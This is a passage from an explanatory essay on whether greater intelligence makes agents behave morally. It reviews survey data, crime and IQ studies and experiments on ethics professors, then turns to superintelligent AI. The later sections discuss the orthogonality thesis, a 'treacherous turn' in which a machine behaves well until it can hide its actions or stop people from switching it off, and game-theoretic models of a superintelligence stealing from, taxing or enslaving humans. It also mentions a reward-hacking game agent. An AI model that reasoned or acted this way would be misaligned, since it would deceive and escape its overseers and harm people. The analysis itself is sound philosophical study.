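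Philosophers are almost evenly divided. The table shows the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. The metaethicists' answers come from Dung, and the other figures come from PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*. The last two rows compare similar groups of departments over time. Their percentages are lower because the totals include people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

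| | Internalism | Externalism |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethicists, 2020 | 41.2% | 44.8% |
| All who answered, 2020 | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Comparable departments, 2009 | 34.9% | 29.8% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 29.6% | 33.2% |

Metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, agree more about whether there are objective moral truths. According to Dung, 65.4% of them accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths, and 25.9% accept or lean towards anti-realism.

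Realism and internalism together seem to provide what the rationalist needs. If there are objective moral truths, and an intelligent enough agent would know them, and knowing them necessarily brings a motive, then such an agent would be motivated to do right. Dung discusses this argument as one about machines, but it applies to any intelligent agent. About 27% of metaethicists would hold both views if holding one were independent of holding the other. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

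### What the amoralist is missing

Even someone who holds both views shouldn't expect much from the argument. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who steals from her department's charity fund without a qualm. An externalist would say that she judges stealing to be wrong but doesn't care. A strong internalist can't say that, because he thinks anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong is motivated not to steal. He doesn't deny that the professor could exist, but he says she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or lacks the concept.

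The two philosophers describe her differently but agree about what happens to the money. Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how learning will affect someone's behaviour. Suppose you define a sincere promise as one that the speaker intends to keep. Everyone who promises sincerely then intends to keep his word, but the definition doesn't make any liar honest. Likewise, if a genuine moral judgement has to include a motive, intelligence alone may not be enough to make one. The professor can know everything in the library about ethics and argue skilfully, yet still not make a genuine moral judgement.

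The motive that comes with a moral judgement can also be too weak to change what someone does, as many internalists accept. The man who found the wallet on the empty street stood to gain about $79 more by keeping it than by returning it. If his judgement that he ought to return it moved him only as much as the prospect of losing $20, he would have the motive that internalism requires and still keep the wallet.

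Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who meet some further condition. If the condition is being practically rational, the claim is no longer just about words, but it is true only if rationality requires people to care about doing right, which Kant and Hume disagreed about. If the condition is being psychologically normal, the claim may well be true of most people. But a person can be highly intelligent without being psychologically normal, as some psychopaths are.

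## Do more intelligent people behave better?

Researchers can use court records as one way to compare the behavior of people with different intelligence test scores. The most complete evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where the army tested nearly every young man and researchers can link his score to any later convictions. Few women did military service, so these studies cover almost only men.

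### Crime and test scores

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The army had tested each man's intelligence at about age 18 and scored it from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average and each step worth about 7.5 IQ points. The sample included 119,195 pairs of full brothers. By 2009, courts had convicted 6.6% of these brothers of at least one violent crime. Those convicted had averaged 3.9 on the test and the rest 5.2, a gap of about ten IQ points. The study's estimates imply that the chance of a violent conviction was about 11% for a man who scored 3, about 6% for one who scored 5, and about 2.5% for one who scored 7.

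Other Nordic studies found similar patterns. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) studied Finnish men born in 1987, and *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) quotes its main figures. *Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) looked at when young Norwegians first faced a criminal charge. *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (AlphaGalileo, 2025) announced research by Sofi Oskarsson and colleagues on Swedish men who had at least one parent with a conviction.

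| Men studied | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21,513 Finns born in 1987 | Lowest three of nine bands and highest three | Lowest had 3.6 times the risk of a felony conviction by age 21 |
| Norwegians born 1977–81 | Lowest ability group and highest | Lowest had 6 to 17 times the peak risk of a first charge, depending on the offence |
| 495,109 Swedes with a convicted parent | Highest three bands and lowest three | Highest had a 60% to 82% lower rate of conviction, depending on the type of crime |

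*Intelligence as a protective factor against offending* (Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues, 2016) combined fifteen studies that followed people over time. Among people at high risk of offending, those of above-average intelligence had 2.32 times the odds of not offending. Among people at low risk the figure was 1.33, which could easily be due to chance. A boy with a safe home and law-abiding friends may have less need of intelligence to avoid crime, but the link between intelligence and offending isn't confined to troubled families. Oskarsson and colleagues found much the same link among 847,677 men whose parents had no convictions.

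### At the top of the scale

In Finland, crime fell fairly steadily as intelligence scores rose, except at the two ends. Men in the second-lowest group offended slightly more than those in the lowest, some of whom may have had carers supervising them. Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* reports that the decline levelled off or reversed slightly at the top. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, also found a curved relation in American survey data. In Sweden, violent crime kept falling up to the highest scores.

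A slight rise at the top is weak evidence. The highest of nine bands usually contains about 4% of people, which would be roughly 860 of the Finns. A dozen extra offenders among them would raise the group's crime rate by 1.4 percentage points. The top band in Sweden also starts at an IQ of about 126, so these tests group bright people with exceptionally intelligent ones.

In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson studied people with much higher scores. He asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, many of them members of a high-IQ society, whether they had committed any of 72 offences. He compared their answers with those of 756 people whose IQ averaged about 115. Overall, the high scorers admitted to more offending. This result is a good reason not to extend the Nordic trend line beyond the scores it was based on. But Oleson's participants were volunteers, and people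 who join a high-IQ society and fill in a long questionnaire about their crimes may not be typical of very intelligent people. Some may also have been more willing to admit offences because they enjoyed doing so.

### Family, schooling and self-control

A bad childhood could lower a boy's test score and also lead him into crime, without the low score causing the crime. The University of Southern Denmark's *Childhood adversity is linked to cognitive ability* (2026) describes a study of more than 360,000 young Danish men in which those who grew up with long-lasting family hardship scored lower. Basto-Pereira and Farrington (2022), in *Developmental predictors of offending and persistence in crime*, reviewed many meta-analyses and concluded that family factors are the strongest predictors of offending.

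Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town. This hardly changed the link between test scores and violent crime, which went from −0.19 to −0.18 on their measure. Social class may not predict crime very well. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites a review of 35 studies in which the average link between class and crime was only −0.09.

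But income says little about whether a father beats his sons, so the team also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing.

| Who is compared | Link between score and violent crime |
|---|---|
| Unrelated men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

The link was weaker for full brothers. If a man who scored 5 had a 6% chance of a violent conviction, an otherwise similar brother who scored 3 would have about an 8% chance. For unrelated men, the figures were 6% and 11%.

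Some of this weakening comes from errors in testing. Luck, such as a bad night's sleep, affects every score, and it explains more of the difference between two brothers because they are similar in ability. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this would reduce −0.19 to between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers. The remaining drop to −0.10 probably reflects the homes they grew up in. Oskarsson and colleagues also found a weaker link between brothers, though most of it remained. So family background explains part of the relation between intelligence and crime, probably less than half.

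Schooling is another possible explanation. A boy who finds lessons hard may come to hate school and spend his days with other boys who hate it. *Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes* reports a meta-analysis of 131 studies in which offenders averaged 85.9 on verbal tests and 93.0 on nonverbal ones. This fits the theory, since schools rely heavily on language. However, Schwartz and colleagues found no sign that verbal ability mattered more than other kinds in Finland. Frisell and colleagues also point out that low scores go with behaviour problems in children too young for school, so bad experiences at school can't be the whole explanation.

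Comparing brothers doesn't rule out self-control as an explanation. Genes influence impulsiveness about as much as intelligence, so the brother with the lower score may also be more impulsive. Swedish army psychologists interviewed conscripts and rated their emotional stability, persistence and ability to cope with stress. In the study of men with a convicted parent, those with the best ratings had a 56% to 75% lower rate of conviction than those with the worst, nearly as large a difference as for intelligence. The ratings and the test scores were only modestly correlated, at 0.39, so many intelligent conscripts must have been unstable or easily discouraged. Raising a man's intelligence without making him more emotionally stable might therefore improve his conduct much less than one would expect from the raw figures.

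### Do clever offenders escape detection?

Court records include only the offenders whom the police have caught. If the police catch intelligent offenders less often, intelligence will seem to prevent more crime than it does. In Finland, the lowest scorers had 3.6 times the recorded felony risk of the highest scorers. If the lowest scorers were twice as likely to be caught, they would actually have offended 1.8 times as often. Differences in detection could explain the whole gap only if the lowest scorers were 3.6 times as likely to be caught, or 17 times as likely for some offences in Norway.

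Researchers can check this by asking people what they have done. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that lower intelligence scores are associated with more crime, both recorded and self-reported. In a 1988 New Zealand study described by Galloway and Pudney, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared young offenders the police had caught with others who admitted to as much delinquency but hadn't been caught. The two groups did not differ significantly in average IQ, and both scored lower than young people who reported no delinquency.

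This is good evidence that the link doesn't arise just because less intelligent offenders are caught more often, at least for ordinary youth crime. But it depends on honest answers, and people clever enough to hide a crime from the police might also hide it on a questionnaire. Frisell and colleagues think differences in detection probably explain part of their result, because less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning.

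Galloway and Pudney add that the chance of detection also affects who decides to offend. An able teenager has more to lose from a criminal record, but if he is also harder to catch, theft becomes more tempting. Skill at avoiding the police should therefore lead clever people to commit more crime than they otherwise would, even though it makes them look more law-abiding in the records.

Intelligent people nonetheless seem to offend less. This fits the enforcement argument reasonably well, because they usually have more to lose, but it also fits the view that they are kinder, or that they can control their tempers. Conviction records don't distinguish between these explanations.

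### White-collar crime

The Nordic studies mostly concern thefts, fights and drugs. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few charges to analyse. Yet intelligence should help an offender most with fraud.

There is much less research on white-collar criminals, and they are hard to compare with other people. Only people a bank has hired can embezzle from it, for example, so embezzlers' test scores partly reflect whom banks hire. Raine and colleagues (2012), in *Increased executive functioning, attention, and cortical thickness in white-collar criminals*, compared 21 people who had committed white-collar crimes with 21 other offenders of similar age, sex, ethnicity and general level of offending. The white-collar group did better on tests of planning, attention and flexible thinking. The sample is so small that this result is only suggestive, and because the study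 compared offenders only with other offenders, it can't show whether able people are more likely to cheat.

Most white-collar criminals aren't masterminds, though. In *Crimes of the Middle Classes* (1991), David Weisburd and colleagues studied people convicted in American federal courts of offences such as tax fraud, bribery and bank embezzlement. Many were fairly ordinary people in modest jobs. The sample included only people who got caught, so it would miss anyone who resembled Hume's knave. The enforcement argument most needs evidence on whether intelligent people commit less fraud than others with the same opportunities, and nobody has good figures on that.

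### Psychopathy

Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, note that meta-analyses have found a weak negative relation between intelligence and psychopathy. Early writers on psychopathy had thought psychopaths were unusually intelligent. One of the meta-analyses, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), put the correlation between intelligence and overall psychopathy at −0.07, which is so close to zero that IQ is almost useless for predicting whether someone is a psychopath.

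The overall figure for psychopathy combines different traits. More intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal part, which covers traits such as superficial charm and manipulating others, and slightly lower on some other parts. The most widely used checklist also counts past crimes towards the score, so the weak negative relation between intelligence and psychopathy may partly repeat what the crime studies found.

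Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which more intelligent psychopaths were, if anything, more violent. These studies were small, but the result would make sense, because intelligence may mainly make someone who doesn't care about other people better at using them.

### What an average says about one person

The gap in intelligence between violent offenders and other men is large for a finding in psychology, but we can infer little about any one man from it. Given the gap that Frisell and colleagues found among full brothers, a randomly chosen Swedish man with a violent conviction would be more intelligent than a randomly chosen Swedish man without one about 30% of the time.

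Most men with low scores also never commit a violent crime. The estimates above imply that about four in five men at the very bottom of the Swedish scale had no conviction for one. If the offenders' scores followed the usual bell curve, about one in six offenders would have scored above the middle band, or more than 2,500 men among the full brothers alone.

*Intelligence and Crime* reports a correlation of about −0.20 between IQ and offending. Squaring this gives 0.04, so intelligence accounts for about 4% of the variation in offending between people. That might be useful to a government planning for a million people, but an employer hiring a treasurer would learn more about a candidate's honesty from her last employer than from an IQ test.

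### Giving and voting

Staying out of court is a low standard of good conduct. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) used the same kind of Swedish army scores to study three things that mostly benefit other people. For 1.2 million people, they checked tax records for charitable gifts, electoral rolls for voting in the 2009 European election, and ownership of environmentally friendly cars. The table shows how much more likely each was for someone who scored one standard deviation higher, about 15 IQ points. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives the published version's figures for all individuals, which are nearly identical.

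| | All individuals | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Twins grow up together, so comparing them removes much of the effect of upbringing. But Elinder and Erixson didn't separate identical from fraternal twins, and fraternal twins can differ genetically in temperament as well as intelligence. The study also found that income, education and family situation explained little of why cleverer people give more. This is some evidence that wealth doesn't produce the whole link between intelligence and good conduct.

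The records miss many kind acts, such as visiting a sick neighbour or putting coins in a collection box. They count a gift to charity only if it came to at least 200 kronor, roughly $20, and the donor gave an identity number. Still, these results are harder to explain by prudence than the crime figures, because a single vote almost never changes the result of an election, and a purely selfish person would therefore have little reason to vote. Experiments in which people divide money have less consistent results. Elinder and Erixson list four in which more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three in which they were more so, and two that found no relation.

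### Do better moral reasoners behave better?

Intelligence might improve conduct by improving moral reasoning. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral reasoning by asking people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scoring the reasons they gave rather than their answers. People who worry only about punishment score lowest, people who appeal to law and social order score higher, and people who appeal to general principles of justice score highest. Someone who gave the enforcement argument as his reason would score low.

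Intelligent people tend to do well on tests of moral reasoning, though possibly because they are good with words. In 1995 Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow examined a popular written test, the Defining Issues Test, and concluded that verbal ability could account for the high scores of gifted adolescents.

Moral judgment scores are somewhat related to behaviour. *The moral judgment of juvenile delinquents* (Stams et al., 2006) combined 50 studies and found that delinquents scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than other young people, a difference that remained after controlling for intelligence. The difference was larger for young people in custody, however, and being punished by guards every day may make a young person think about punishment more than before.

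Kohlberg reported in 1975 that when children had a chance to cheat on a test, 70% of those at the lowest level of moral reasoning cheated, compared with 55% at the middle level and 15% of those who showed some principled reasoning. He noted that moral reasoning couldn't be the only influence, since some of the children in the last group cheated too.

Sometimes a specific mistake in reasoning leads to bad behaviour. *Intelligence and Moral Development* retells the case of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who shouted obscenities at a member of staff when she tried to inspect his bag, which held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. The other young men in his support group understood why he was upset, but pointed out that she was following the rules and that he had no reason to think she would take the photographs. Mac may have been intelligent, but he had assumed the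 worst without considering her point of view, and he needed other people to show him this.

### Ethics professors

If skill in moral reasoning makes people better, ethics professors should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five American states. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails and eating meat. They checked some answers, for example by looking up voting records and sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

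The ethicists behaved no better overall. About six in ten professors in each group answered the emails. The ethicists had much stricter opinions on eating meat than professors outside philosophy, but there was no statistically clear difference in what the three groups ate.

| | Thought regularly eating beef or pork was morally bad | Ate such meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
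| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Schwitzgebel had earlier looked for missing books in university libraries, in *Do ethicists steal more books?* (2009). Obscure ethics books, the kind only specialists would borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This is weaker evidence than the survey because nobody knows who took the books.

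Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries (2019). Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most questions, and on some they had more lenient opinions. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists disapproved of eating meat more than their colleagues did and also reported eating less of it.

These surveys compare professors with other professors. A chemist and an ethicist may be equally intelligent, so the results bear on whether expertise in ethics improves conduct, not on whether intelligence does. They also don't show that studying ethics has no effect. People who are worried about their own morals may be drawn to the subject, and studying it may have made them better than they would otherwise have been. Still, two careful tests have not supported the expectation that experts on right and wrong will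 do right more often.

Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than simply good. If so, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may see her colleagues eating steak and conclude that she is no worse than they are if she eats it too.

### A class on eating meat

An experiment can show more than a survey about the effects of moral argument. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran one with 1,332 university students for *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). Half read a philosophical article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other half read and discussed an article about giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video on their topic. The team then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

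Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in each group included meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The team had expected the class to affect opinions more than purchases, but the students who had studied meat gave up about one meat purchase in seven.

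The video might have caused the effect by disgusting the students. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same philosophers therefore had 730 students read and discuss the article but showed only half of them a video with footage from factory farms. The share of purchases with meat fell from 30% to 23%, and the video made no clear difference. Every student read the article, so there was no untreated group to rule out other causes, such as a change in the menu.

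Together, the two experiments are the best evidence that moral argument can change what people do when nobody will punish or reward them. They support Singer's view that reasoning can carry people beyond their own interests. But the effect was modest, and the receipts can't show whether it lasted for years. Hume could also accept these results. Most students presumably disliked cruelty to animals before the class, and they learned something from the article about where their lunch came from. Someone who didn't mind cruelty could have understood the article equally well and still ordered meat.

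### Finding reasons for what you want

A good reasoner can also use her skill to defend a conclusion she already likes. In a 1991 study, David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on both sides of public issues. People with higher IQs listed more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this kind of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The dilemmas differed in whether a person harmed someone as a means of saving others or only as a side effect of saving them. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. They appear to have reacted to the cases first and then accepted whatever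 principle fitted their reactions, though they may have felt they were reasoning from the principle.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) made a stronger claim in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, that people who are good with numbers are more biased by their politics when they interpret data. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures that is easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same figures were about gun control, they did so mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. But Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the study and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. It is safer to conclude that intelligence doesn't protect people from this bias than that it makes the bias worse.

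Benjamin Franklin writes in his *Autobiography* that as a young man he had given up eating animals and considered catching fish a kind of unprovoked murder. When his ship was becalmed off Block Island, the crew began frying cod, which he had always loved. He hesitated until he remembered seeing smaller fish taken out of the stomachs of larger ones. He reasoned that if fish ate each other, he could eat them, and he had a hearty dinner.

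## Would a machine more intelligent than humans have reason to be moral?

Benjamin Franklin wanted the cod before he found a reason to eat it, so his intelligence served an appetite he already had. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine could use any amount of intelligence to serve almost any goal. His examples include machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, would be very good at making paperclips and at dealing with anyone who tried to stop it.

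Such a machine might still behave well, either because it recognised what was right and was motivated by that, or because behaving well got it more paperclips.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph.

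The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system can't have very complicated goals, because it wouldn't have enough memory for them. A machine that could rewrite itself and had an urgent goal of becoming stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that an engineer could easily give a machine the goal she intended. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to make a machine that counts sand than one with human values. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that current methods could produce superintelligences with a huge variety of goals, and that researchers would find those goals hard to predict or shape. That may be true, but it depends on how training works, so the thesis alone can't establish it.

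Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but Bostrom counts him as intelligent if he plans well. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't depend on Hume being right about reason and desire. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the ability needed to grasp them, or have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

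Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward someone specifies. Nobody could build AIXI, but he argues that physically possible superintelligences could also have almost any goal. He then argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, or more so, they can give it any of a very wide range of goals.

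### Could a superintelligence question its own goals?

Peter Singer applied his view of reasoning to machines in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He suggested that if good reasoners are better able to take an impartial standpoint, there is some reason to expect superintelligent beings to do the most good they can, even if nobody takes special care to make them that way. But in Singer's story about the hunter, people begin to reason about ethics because they have to defend their conduct to the rest of the group, and a machine much stronger than everyone else wouldn't have to.

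Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a goal that someone else has set, but object to its use in the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, that argument combines the thesis with the premise that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that this premise requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, whereas the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises don't support the conclusion, because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

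Müller and Cannon use board games to illustrate the problem. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. An ordinary chess program can think only about chess, so it is no threat. To become a threat, it would have to think more widely and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of that couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning.

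A machine whose only goal is to win has a reason to take its off switch into account, because being switched off would stop it winning. It could probably also understand the idea that other things are more important than winning, but since that idea doesn't help it win, it could understand it perfectly and still do nothing about it.

Dung replies to Müller and Cannon in much the same way. A superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips would judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, even if it were the best moral reasoner in the world and could reconsider its goals at any time. It would make fewer paperclips if it gave up that goal for ethics.

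People do revise their final goals, which weakens this reply. Dung suggests that the final goals of humans may really be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. That seems weak, since people have starved themselves to death for a political cause. His better suggestion is that humans and machines are very different, and that a machine's goals may come from a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning.

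Müller and Cannon also accept that a powerful machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. That risk still matters in deciding how careful to be, whichever sense of "intelligence" philosophers prefer.

### Learning facts and values together

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, offers a reason to expect that intelligent machines would usually be moral, even if they needn't be. According to Dung, Railton suggests that a system may learn to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation while learning to respond to relevant features in general. If so, its ethical sense would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

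A robot learning to nurse people has to notice when a patient is in pain, afraid or too proud to ask for help, or it will be bad at predicting what patients will do. So it may well have to learn a lot of what a kind nurse knows. But a torturer needs to notice pain too, so this knowledge wouldn't by itself make the robot kind. The evidence from psychopaths is also weaker than it first seems, because the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is close to zero.

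The argument from moral realism and internalism, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is no more reassuring about machines than about human amoralists. If a machine called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would say that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

He thinks a critic of the orthogonality thesis would instead have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or acquire certain abilities. Current methods give some evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts itself to get more. Engineers can choose almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare for the system to learn from, and the system will get better at earning it. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game.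 The program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, because this scored more than finishing the race.

But racing a boat in a game is a narrow skill, and Dung concedes that nobody knows whether broad skills can be combined with different goals as freely. Perhaps a system can learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks only if its rewards are of certain kinds. Its abilities would then limit what its goals could be. He adds that his argument may not apply to systems that learn in other ways.

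This is a gap in the case for orthogonality, but filling it might not help us much. Broad training might work only for machines that are curious, persistent and good at cooperating with other machines, and none of those traits would stop a machine from harming people.

Evolution may have put some values into every intelligent creature we know of. Bostrom thinks an alien from a social species might well be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. He expects much less of an artificial mind, because it needn't have evolved. A machine that copied a human brain might inherit human motives, though they could become corrupted in the copying or later. A machine that learns from human writing might also pick up human values. But evolved loyalty to a group doesn't protect outsiders, and people who evolved in groups wrote the Fugitive Slave Act. If humans were outsiders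 to a society of machines, we would need the machines to have inherited something better than our average behaviour.

### Good behaviour under supervision

Fox and Shulman doubted that self-interest would keep a machine behaving well for long if insight could not make it moral. According to Lincoln Cannon, Fox warned in his 2010 talk that people may be unable to monitor, punish and reward a superintelligence. *Benevolence* (2012), an entry Fox edited on the forum LessWrong, states that a machine has an instrumental reason to treat humans well only while the two are roughly equal in power.

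The enforcement argument reverses above a certain level of intelligence. A machine slightly more intelligent than humans would foresee our sanctions and obey to avoid them. A much more intelligent one might avoid them by hiding what it did, or by making sure nobody could switch it off. A patient machine that expected to become that strong would also behave well in the meantime, so we could infer little from its good record about what it would do later. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

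Bostrom suggests that a machine might instead make promise-keeping one of its final goals, and let others verify this, in order to get useful deals. It would then be like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, except that others could check its disposition by reading its program. This works only if the machine wants deals with us in particular and we can understand what it shows us. Two superintelligences might easily check each other's programs, while humans could not and would have to trust what the machines told them.

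A machine that treats people well as a means is also unlikely to start valuing them for their own sake. *Benevolence* gives the same reason as Dung, that an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. Bostrom's promise-keeper is an exception because changing its goals helps it achieve the ones it already has.

Cannon agrees that builders should take great care but thinks Fox was too pessimistic. Fox had used horses as an example of how little instrumental kindness helps the weak, and Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* attributes the growth of moral concern largely to practical advantages and disadvantages, and only modestly to principle. It predicts that our own standing will depend on things like how much trouble it is to deal with humans.

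Cannon also asks whether a machine could go on winning at chess or making money if it destroyed the world in which those things are possible. That is a good question about money, which is worthless without other people to accept it, but the argument gives no protection against a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

### Trade, tribute and theft

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc for its paperclips. He asks when the machine would do better to buy the zinc or take only part of it than to take it all. Each case he considers puts humans in a worse position than the last.

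In the first case, people can still punish the machine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that buying the zinc is worth 4 to the machine, and stealing it is worth 6 if the theft goes unpunished and −3 if it is punished. If people lose 5 from the theft and would lose 2 by punishing it, they will punish it. The machine foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will let the theft go, so the machine steals. Thompson infers that people may put up with small thefts by machines, as they put up with some crime now.

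This model favors people by assuming that they always notice the theft. With the same numbers, the machine does better by stealing if the chance that people detect and punish it is below about 22%. A superintelligence might well be able to keep the chance that low.

In the second case, nobody can punish the machine, but there are other superintelligences nearby and people can move. The local one can take all the zinc now, worth 100, or take 30 every year. If it takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, and from then on it gets only 10 a year. Write S for what it gets by taking everything, T for its yearly share if it takes only part, and s for what it gets each year after people leave. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taking part is at least as good when the discount factor is high enough:

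δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here the threshold discount factor is 70/90, or about 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking part is worth 300 to the machine, compared with 190 for taking everything.

In the third case, people have no rival to flee to. The same formula applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more than they need. The machine does best to tax them instead of looting them, like a ruler who expects to stay in power. Thompson takes this comparison from the economist Mancur Olson. The machine might promise a fixed tax rate if people would then produce enough extra zinc to make up for it.

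Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. That may be right, but being able to live for a very long time doesn't guarantee patience. A machine that thinks a rival will destroy it next year has strong reason to take the zinc today.

In the last case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. If people have already made a lot of zinc, it steals all of it. So they make only what they need to live on and offer to make more if the machine pays first. If the zinc is worth 10 points to the machine on delivery, and it could earn 6 points by ignoring people and doing something else, it pays in advance as long as it values a point later at 0.6 or more of a point now. Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

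| People can | The machine does best to | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Punish it | Buy the zinc | It steals the zinc |
| Only move to a rival | Take part each year | It takes everything and people leave |
| Only produce less in future | Tax them | It takes everything, then whatever they still make |
| Only refuse to produce until it pays | Pay in advance | It ignores them and they live at subsistence |

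Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. Humans can't impose credible sanctions.
2. They have nowhere else to go.
3. The superintelligence is short-sighted.

Thompson acknowledges that avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. He accepts that a superintelligence might enslave people, and he argues that a patient slave owner would feed, educate and heal them when it raised their output. The machine's self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty but not from profitable cruelty, such as the whippings slaveholders in the American South used to make people pick cotton faster. In this model, a more far-sighted machine takes less from people out of prudence rather than morality, because it can take more from them later.

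### Will human work still be worth having?

In the second and third cases, the machine's restraint depends on s, the amount it gets each year after taking everything. I set s at 10 because only people were making zinc. If the machine used what it had stolen to build its own mines, s would be higher.

| What it gets each year after taking everything | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
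| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None is high enough |

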